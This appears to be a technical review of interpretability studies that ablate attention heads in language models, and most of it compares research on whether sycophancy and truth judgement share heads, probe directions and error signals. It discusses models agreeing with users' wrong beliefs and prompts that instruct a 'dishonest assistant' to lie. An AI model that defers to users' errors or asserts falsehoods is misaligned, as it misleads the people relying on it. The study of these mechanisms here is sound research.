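Their linear-separability score is the accuracy of a linear support vector machine, a classifier that, like logistic regression, draws a flat boundary between the classes. Its inputs are the final layer's activations at the last token, reduced to at most five principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. According to the paper's formula, the classifier is scored on its own training examples, although using so few dimensions limits overfitting.

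Accuracy and AUROC have different scales. If the assumptions behind the earlier d′ formula for AUROC hold and the classes are equally common, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d′/2). Combining the two formulas gives a rough conversion of the paper's results from ablating the quarter of layers that mattered most for each task.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Implied AUROC before | Implied AUROC after |
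|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.55 | above 0.999 | 0.57 |
| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Arithmetic lost more accuracy than grammar (0.44 against 0.36), but the two losses would be almost equal in AUROC, at about 0.43 and 0.44.

A more serious difference from an ordinary probe is that principal components are computed without the labels. Suppose the class means are 4 apart along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A probe that reads this direction has an AUROC of 0.998. The total variance along it is 1 + (4/2)² = 5, so if five unrelated directions each have a variance above 5, the top five components leave out the informative direction and the score falls to about 0.5. Ablation can change which directions vary most, so the score could fall even if the label is still easy to read from the full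 residual stream, or rise without the model gaining any information.

### Searching for sufficient heads

Chowdhary and colleagues looked for a small set of heads in which any ten are enough to restore part of the lost score. "Enough" means reaching

threshold = ablated score + ε × (intact score − ablated score)

with ε set to 0.25. For arithmetic, this is 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.44 = 0.66, so a group of ten heads counts as sufficient if it restores only a quarter of the loss.

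Testing every set of heads would take too long, so the researchers used a random search. They first ablated all heads in five neighbouring layers at a time to find the most important quarter of the layers. Starting with those layers ablated, they drew ten random groups of heads and switched each group back on in turn. If the worst group missed the threshold, they discarded its heads. If it passed, they tried smaller groups, down to ten heads. They ran the search 20 times for each task and counted how often each head was kept.

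The heads selected for grammar were mainly in layers 0 to 6, and those for word problems were in layers 0 to 3 and 11 to 20. Arithmetic heads were spread across the model. Some heads, which the paper calls "super-heads", were selected in almost every search for grammar or for arithmetic. Word problems had no super-heads, which Chowdhary and colleagues attribute to the variety of skills those problems require.

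Noise is another possible explanation. The threshold for word problems was about 0.61, only 0.05 above the ablated score. With 100 examples, an accuracy near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the worst of ten groups could easily miss the threshold by chance. The search would then discard somewhat different heads each time. The paper reports that the selected heads varied between searches and suggests that several different sets of heads may serve the same function.

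Chowdhary and colleagues found hardly any overlap between tasks among the super-heads, although their paper's list of contributions mentions shared ones. They measured overlap by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. When they included less frequently selected heads, grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20%. With a stricter cut-off, this fell to about 9%, slightly below the 10% for arithmetic and word problems.

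The paper concludes that grammar and arithmetic share many weak heads, while arithmetic and word problems share stronger ones. The difference between 9% and 10% is too small to support much of this conclusion. Whether a 20% overlap is high depends on the size of the sets, because two random sets that each contain a third of the heads would overlap by that much. The paper compares the overlaps with each other but doesn't give the overlap expected by chance.

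These results bear only on the claim about shared heads, and they suggest that the tasks share some of the less important heads. They are weak evidence that the tasks are separate, since a task with several interchangeable sets of heads might share a set that the search did not select. The main omission is that Chowdhary and colleagues did not ablate the grammar heads and measure the arithmetic score, or the reverse. They also did not compare the selected heads with random heads from the same layers, or say whether they replaced ablated outputs with zeros or averages. Because every task used the same yes-or-no format, a control would also need to check whether the final-layer classifier detected the upcoming "yes" or "no" instead of anything specific to grammar or arithmetic.

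### Cross-task ablation and the remaining gap

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, and measured how ablating them affected other tasks. This is an off-diagonal measurement for mathematics, but it uses task performance instead of a probe.

| Ablation | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General tasks |
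|---|---|---|---|
| Five GSM8K heads, zeroed | −40.6% | −60.2% | −1.0% |
| Five GSM8K heads, replaced by averages | −36.3% | −55.4% | −1.0% |

Ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and hardly affected arithmetic, so the damage from ablating the selected heads does not look like general damage. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results, which suggests that the heads' variation between prompts matters. These results are evidence that word problems and arithmetic depend on some of the same heads, and the overlap in *K-MSHC* is much weaker evidence against this. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and a search for interchangeable heads can exclude a head that is necessary for a task. The ablation still does not show whether the heads supply the same information in both tasks.

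*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ablated a set of "repetition heads" in a model and examined up to 73 later heads associated with concepts. It checked whether each later head represented the same items as similar to one another in multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Task accuracy fell after the ablation, but this measure did not, and removing random heads lowered it more. The study also applied a frozen logistic classifier to head outputs after ablation, but it reported the classifier's accuracy, not AUROCs for two behaviours.

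Jain et al. and *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* also tested how ablating the same heads affected several behaviours, but neither study applied probes to the ablated model.

Pandey's experiment would need the least extra work. Scoring both frozen probes on the held-out prompts with the shared heads zeroed would give the missing AUROCs, and zeroing each behaviour's selected heads separately would fill in the off-diagonal cells.

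## Sycophancy and lying

Researchers disagree about whether a model uses the same mechanism to agree with a user's error and to judge a statement false. Pandey found that largely the same attention heads respond to errors in both settings. Genadi and colleagues found limited overlap, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for factual truth barely detect sycophancy. The studies' conclusions conflict more than their results do, because the three studies define sycophancy and measure overlap differently.

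Pandey calls the true-or-false contrast "lying", although the model is only asked to judge statements. "Lying" here means an internal signal that separates false assertions from true ones. In a separate contrast, "instructed lying", the model is told to assert something false.

### How much the head rankings overlap

Pandey used 200 pairs of prompts for each behaviour and ranked the heads by

importance = ‖ā⁺ − ā⁻‖

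where ā⁺ and ā⁻ are a head's average outputs at the last token on positive and negative prompts, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. This ranking does not use a probe or the model's answers. It measures how much a head's output depends on whether the claim is wrong, even if nothing later in the model reads the difference.

Two random lists of the same lengths would share about one head.

| Model | Heads in model | Heads in each list | Shared heads | Share |
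|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 32 | 24 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,560 | 51 | 30 | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 79% |

Across all twelve models, the two lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. Pandey tested whether this overlap could arise just because important heads cluster in the same layers for both behaviours, by shuffling the heads within each layer 10,000 times. In all eight models tested, the real overlap was significantly larger than the overlap after shuffling (p < 0.0001). The Gemma-2-2B result also held on a second set of questions, where the lists again shared 13 of 15 heads.

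Some of the overlap does not depend on judging correctness. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false contrast in Gemma-2-2B with another factual task, the lists still shared 13 heads if the task required a judgement of correctness, and five if it did not. Unrelated contrasts based on sentiment or topic overlapped with sycophancy at four to seven times the chance level, compared with 12 times for truth judgement in Gemma-2-2B.

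When heads are ranked by their effect on the answer, the overlap between the two behaviours is less consistent across models. Pandey ran the model on a wrong claim, replaced one head's output with its output on a right claim, and measured how much the answer changed. The two behaviours shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is still well above the 0.2 expected by chance, but the smaller overlap suggests that many of the 21 shared heads in Llama-3.1-8B's original ranking respond to errors in both settings without being among the most influential heads for both answers.

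Pandey also used path patching to measure the effect of individual connections between heads, and from heads to the output. The effects on the two behaviours had a correlation of 0.993 across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, and the same correlation across 229 connections in Phi-4. This is strong evidence that the same routes can influence both answers, though a few connections with very large effects could account for most of the correlation.

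For instructed lying, the overlap with sycophancy was usually smaller. The two lists of heads shared six of 15 in Gemma-2-2B and ten of 40 in Phi-4, but 25 of 34 in Qwen3-8B. The lying prompts told a "dishonest assistant" to assert a particular wrong answer, while the honest prompts asked for a truthful answer without suggesting one. Some heads could therefore rank highly because they respond to the instruction or to the presence of a suggested answer.

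### What happened when Pandey zeroed the shared heads

Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with wrong beliefs from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge.

As a control, Pandey compared the shared heads in six models with random heads whose output matrices had the same norm. Pandey measured the change in the logit difference, which is the model's score for agreeing minus its score for disagreeing. The paper calls this experiment patching in one place and zeroing in another, but defines the change as the logit difference with the heads zeroed minus the baseline.

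| Model | Shared heads | Size-matched heads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 | 6.4 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | 117 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 | 2.8 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 | opposite signs |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 | 27 |

The control is convincing for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B, but weak for Mistral-7B, where heads of matching size had two-thirds of the effect. The ratio of 117 for Qwen3-8B is large mainly because the matched heads had almost no effect. Random heads matched only in number shifted the score by −0.15, which gives a ratio of about 11. Matching the heads' matrices also does not fully match their outputs, because a head with a large matrix may still produce little output on these prompts.

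### Does unchanged accuracy fit a shared error signal?

Even if the model uses an error signal from the heads to judge statements, removing those heads can leave its accuracy unchanged when other components supply enough of the same signal.

Suppose the model answers "true" or "yes" when a score is positive and "false" or "no" when it is negative. The shared heads add 2 to the score for a correct claim and subtract 2 for a wrong one, and other components likewise add or subtract 1. When a user states a belief, the tendency to agree adds another 2.

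| Prompt | Score, intact | Score, heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | +3 | +1 |
| False statement | −3 | −1 |
| User's belief is right | +5 | +3 |
| User's belief is wrong | −1 | +1 |

Zeroing changes only the answer to the wrong belief. Sycophancy rises from 0% to 100% while accuracy on bare statements stays at 100%, even though the model uses the same signal for both. Gemma-2-2B's unchanged accuracy therefore does not rule out a shared signal.

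It is also compatible with two other explanations. On true-or-false prompts, the heads might write a readable error signal that the model does not use, or they might simply push the model towards "no" when a user states a belief. Pandey found some support for a general push of this kind. In Gemma-2-2B, one end of the shared direction raises the scores of words like "neither" and "nothing", and the other end raises the scores of words like "yep" and "agreed".

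Measuring how strongly the model favours the right answer would help separate these explanations. In the example, the gap between true and false statements shrinks from 6 to 2, even though accuracy does not change. If the heads played no part in truth judgement, the gap would stay at 6.

Qwen3-8B's unchanged accuracy of 50% is not useful evidence. If half the statements were true, 50% is chance, and a model that answered "true" every time would get that score before and after the ablation. Qwen2.5-32B's result is more informative because its accuracy started at 68.5% and fell only to 67.5%.

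### Differences between models

Zeroing the shared heads does not always make a model more sycophantic. It lowered agreement by 61 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, which had agreed with every wrong belief before the ablation. Removing an error signal that holds back agreement should raise agreement instead.

Mean ablation of the same heads left Qwen3-8B's agreement at 100%. Pandey attributes this to a ceiling, but a rate of 100% can still fall, as it did under zeroing. More likely, the heads' average output pushes Qwen3-8B towards agreement whatever the user believes. Zeroing removes that push, while mean ablation keeps it. The 61-point fall would then be weak evidence that the heads carry an error signal.

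The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters also changed little under mean ablation. In Llama-3.1-70B, mean-ablating 57 shared heads raised sycophancy by 3.5 percentage points (confidence interval −10 to +17). In Llama-3.3-70B, the rise was 3 points, compared with none for random heads. Pandey attributes the first result to redundancy, since 57 heads are only about 1% of the total, and the second to a low starting rate of 3.5%. However, a low starting rate leaves plenty of room for a rise, and sycophancy did rise in Gemma-2-2B.

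Projection ablation, which removes the sycophancy direction from the residual stream, had larger effects in both Llama models. It raised agreement with wrong beliefs by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. This fits Pandey's explanation that many heads write along the same direction, so removing a few of them makes little difference. In Gemma-2-27B, agreement with wrong beliefs rose from 10.5% to 100%. Pandey did not check how much these projections damaged the models on neutral text, so some of the effect may be general damage.

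In Mistral-7B, Pandey projected out each behaviour's direction and measured the effect on the other, which is close to the off-diagonal measurement in the full test. Removing the sycophancy direction increased the "lying gap", a measure of how differently the model treats true and false statements, to 1.11 times its original size. Removing the truth direction reduced the corresponding sycophancy measure by 14%. This looks like a weak one-way dependence, much less than the 75% overlap between the model's head rankings might suggest.

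### Whether the probes transfer

Probe transfer tests for shared information more directly than head overlap does. Pandey trained probes on the sycophancy contrast and tested them on true-or-false prompts.

| Model | AUROC on true-or-false prompts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 14 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.61 |

The two Gemma-2-2B results show how much the layer matters. The 0.83 comes from the layer where the probe performed best. If Pandey chose that layer for its transfer score, 0.83 is probably too high.

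Qwen3-8B provides the clearest evidence that a model can register an error and still agree. It agreed with every wrong belief, yet its residual stream contained a signal that separated right beliefs from wrong ones and also true statements from false ones. This contradicts "blind agreement", at least if that means the model does not distinguish the beliefs at all. But the probe only shows that the information is readable. The model's 50% accuracy on true-or-false questions suggests that it may not use the information even when judging bare statements. The probe could also be tracking something that usually accompanies errors, such as unfamiliar answers.

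Training a model to be less sycophantic had little effect on transfer. Pandey trained Mistral-7B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This cut its sycophancy from 28% to 2%, but transfer AUROC fell only from 0.844 to 0.836. In Gemma-2-2B, the same training cut sycophancy from 52% to 28%, and transfer AUROC at layer 14 fell from 0.674 to 0.648. Both drops are within the 0.05 margin that Pandey had decided beforehand to treat as equivalent. Measured by d′, the Gemma-2-2B probe lost 16% of its separation and the Mistral-7B probe lost 3%, so the evidence for no change is stronger in Mistral-7B.

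The head rankings show a similar pattern for Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Training can evidently reduce sycophancy without removing most of the overlap.

### Ying and colleagues' weaker transfer

Ying and colleagues trained logistic probes on five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, these probes generally transferred well to one another's statements. A probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Probes trained on all the kinds except ethics reached only 0.62 on sycophancy in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chat assistants, the score was 0.74 for both. Ying and colleagues infer that this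 later training moves sycophancy away from other representations of truth.

The sycophancy prompts paired a multiple-choice science question with a user who claimed expertise. In the positive examples, the user preferred a different answer from the one the model had given on its own, and the model switched to it. In the negative examples, the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model therefore agreed with the user in both classes, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting agreement alone.

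These labels differ from Pandey's because they depend on what the model did. Ying and colleagues also tried keeping only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so that the user was wrong in every positive example and right in every negative one. The results were similar, so the difference in labels may matter less than which examples the positive class includes. Their positive class contains only cases where the model gave in, which happened on 8.5% of questions for Llama-3.3-70B and more often when the model was less confident. The error signal may be weak in those cases. Pandey's contrast includes every wrong belief, even those the model rejects.

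The studies also read activations at different points. Pandey used the end of the prompt, before the model answered, while Ying and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the reply. By then, the model has committed to an answer, and its representation of the original error might have weakened.

Weak transfer does not rule out a shared direction. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, including sycophancy, and it performed well on each. They conclude that models have both general truth directions and directions that work only for particular kinds of truth, and that a probe trained on one kind can miss the general directions.

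But joint training can also succeed when the signals for two behaviours are unrelated. In the earlier example of one head writing a·u + b·v, neither probe transfers, but a single probe along u + v still separates each behaviour's classes with an AUROC of Φ(2), or 0.977, because it adds the two signals together. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions could be combinations of specific ones. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B along a general direction, it became slightly worse at favouring correct answers, while most of the specific directions made it better.

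### Pandey's reconciliation

Pandey argues that the type of probe explains the weaker transfer. A logistic probe trained on the full residual stream can pick up details specific to one task, but the difference between class means mainly captures what the two tasks share. The full probes had a cosine of about 0.1, while the paper attributes the AUROC of 0.83 to mean-difference directions.

Comparing the two studies cannot confirm this, because they also used different models, prompts and labels. Ying and colleagues tried mean-difference probes too, but they chose logistic ones based on transfer between kinds of true and false statement, not transfer to sycophancy. Testing both kinds of probe on the same activations would show whether it is true.

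The low cosine is also weak evidence that the probes rely on different information. Ying and colleagues compared the ordinary cosine with a version that takes into account how much the activations vary in each direction:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test prompts. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0, but their scores have a correlation of 99/101, or about 0.98, because the first coordinate accounts for nearly all the variation in both scores.

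The adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The adjusted cosine would therefore be a better measure for Pandey's probes too.

### Are Genadi and colleagues' results in conflict with Pandey's?

Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy probes with probes for a "truthful" direction from earlier work. About ten of the top 32 heads (32%) were the same for both, compared with about four expected by chance among Gemma-3-4B's 272 heads. Pandey found much more overlap in most models, although the two studies ranked heads differently.

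The two probe directions within each head had an average cosine of −0.22. One direction points towards truth and the other towards abandoning a correct answer, so a shared signal should give a negative cosine, and this value is weak evidence of a connection. Genadi and colleagues instead interpret the mild opposition as a sign that the two behaviours are largely separable.

The steering results are stronger evidence that the mechanisms differ. Steering along the truthful direction made the model more accurate both before and after the user's challenge, but did not change how often it abandoned a correct answer. Steering along the sycophancy direction made the model abandon correct answers much less often and barely affected accuracy.

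Pandey attributes the limited overlap to differences in prompt format, and says that identical templates for the two tasks avoid the problem. But the templates in the paper's appendix differ. One contains the question "Am I correct?" and the other contains a request for a true-or-false judgement.

More importantly, the user in Pandey's study states a specific belief, which the model can compare with its stored knowledge, while the user in Genadi and colleagues' study only doubts the model's answer and gives it no new claim to evaluate. The two kinds of sycophancy may well depend on different heads.

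### Heads that carry the user's opinion

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this difference directly. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named a wrong option. They then replaced each head's output at the last token with the same head's output on a prompt without the user's opinion, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

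To separate the effect of the opinion from ordinary answering, they also used prompts that swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one. This changes the letter the model should give without introducing an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads that mattered fell into two groups: "answer-retrieval heads", from layer 17 onwards, which mattered for both the swapped letters and the opinion, and "opinion heads", in earlier layers, which mattered only for the opinion.

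The opinion heads' outputs encoded the answer that the user preferred, but not the correct answer. Zeroing a single opinion head raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the user stated a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points when the user stated no opinion. When the user described an answer without naming it, eight of the top ten heads were the same as for a stated opinion. The opinion heads mattered much less when the user only asked "Are you sure?". Only four of the top ten heads were the same, and the heads' effects had a correlation of just 0.27 with their effects for a stated opinion.

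This helps explain why Pandey reached a different conclusion from Genadi and colleagues. A stated belief and a general expression of doubt lead to similar behaviour, but in Llama-3.1-8B that behaviour depends on substantially different attention heads in each case. A result for one kind of sycophancy may not apply to the other.

Chen and colleagues argue that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness and not the user's opinion. Every prompt in Pandey's sycophancy contrast contains an opinion, so heads that respond to errors rank above heads that carry right and wrong opinions equally well, whose average outputs are similar in both classes. The two studies may therefore have found different parts of the same process, one carrying what the user believes and the other carrying whether it is wrong.

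The effects of zeroing heads mostly fit this explanation, except in Qwen3-8B. Models become less sycophantic when opinion heads are zeroed, as expected if the opinion no longer reaches them, and Gemma-2-2B becomes more sycophantic when Pandey's heads are zeroed, as expected if it no longer receives the objection. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, so comparing their lists of heads for those models would test the explanation directly.

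The studies disagree more clearly about what happens after the model receives the opinion. Pandey believes that the model detects the error and later components override it. As evidence, the paper uses the logit lens, which projects each layer's residual stream onto the output vocabulary to show which answer it favours. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between prompts where the model disagreed with the opinion and prompts where it agreed was largest at layer 19 and more than halved by the final layer. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference did not shrink. Because this method compares two groups of prompts, it does not show that the middle layers favoured the right answer on prompts where the model agreed with the opinion.

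Chen and colleagues used the same method and found that, with a wrong opinion in the prompt, all four options stayed near chance until layer 16, after which the user's option rose. The right answer never led before that. They conclude that the opinion biases which answer the model retrieves. If so, the model does not first reach the right answer and then override it on these questions. However, they asked the model for the answer itself, whereas Pandey asked it whether a claim was correct, which may require it to detect an error first.

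### The hard case of agreement on opinions

Pandey also studied agreement on matters with no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In all five models tested, many more heads ranked highly for all three of opinion agreement, sycophancy and truth judgement than expected by chance. Gemma-2-2B had four such heads, compared with an expected 0.08. But the opinion direction was nearly orthogonal to the direction for factual errors, with an absolute cosine below 0.14 in every model. The average cosine between the sycophancy and truth-judgement directions within the most important heads was between 0.43 and 0.81 in the six models measured.

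The heads that opinion agreement and sycophancy share may write two unrelated directions, so zeroing them could cause a drop for both behaviours without any shared error signal. Opinion agreement would be a demanding control for the full test because it shares some heads with sycophancy but not the same direction.

Zeroing the common heads had small and inconsistent effects on opinion agreement. Agreement fell by 6.5 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B, did not change in Qwen3-8B, and showed no clear change in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-70B. The heads' output varies with the opinion contrast, but the models' answers do not seem to depend much on that output.

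Sentiment is an imperfect control because it also overlaps with truth judgement. Pandey decomposed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into 65,536 learned features and compared the 100 most important for each task. Sycophancy and truth judgement shared 41 of these features, while truth judgement and film-review sentiment shared 32. Some of the overlap between sycophancy and truth judgement may therefore be a general signal for evaluating text. Zeroing the shared heads could reduce the accuracy of a film-review probe even if those heads also carry a more specific error signal.

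### Predictions for the missing measurement

Pandey did not measure how zeroing the shared heads affects either probe's AUROC. The competing explanations make different predictions for frozen probes that read the residual stream after those heads. The last column is for the sycophancy probe tested on true-or-false prompts. Its AUROC was 0.83 in the intact Gemma-2-2B.

| Explanation | Sycophancy probe | Truth probe | Sycophancy probe on true-or-false prompts |
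|---|---|---|---|
| The heads supply most of a shared error signal | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| The heads supply a shared signal, but truth judgement has other sources | Falls | Falls slightly | Falls |
| The heads write separate information for each behaviour | Falls | Falls | Was never far above chance |
| The heads only push the model towards or away from agreement | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

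Pandey's two descriptions of the heads correspond to different rows. If the heads carry the signal that a statement is wrong, the truth probe's performance should fall at least slightly. If they control deference and not knowledge, it should stay the same. Gemma-2-2B's unchanged accuracy fits the second or the last row, while its transfer AUROC of 0.83 is evidence against the third. Refitting the truth probe would help distinguish the first two rows, because the refitted probe should recover if the signal has other sources.

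If sycophancy and truth judgement instead depend on separate heads, zeroing the heads that rank highly only for sycophancy should lower the sycophancy probe's AUROC and leave the truth probe's unchanged. Gemma-2-2B is a poor model for this test because it has only two such heads. Phi-4 has 24, and another 24 that rank highly only for truth judgement.

Projection ablation could then test whether the behaviours share a direction as well as heads. If the random variation is equal in all directions, removing the truth direction multiplies another probe's d′ by √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the two directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the residual-stream directions for sycophancy and truth judgement have a cosine of 0.664, so the sycophancy probe should lose about 25% of its d′. The opinion probe, with a cosine below 0.14, should lose no more than about 1%, even though zeroing the heads might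 damage both probes.
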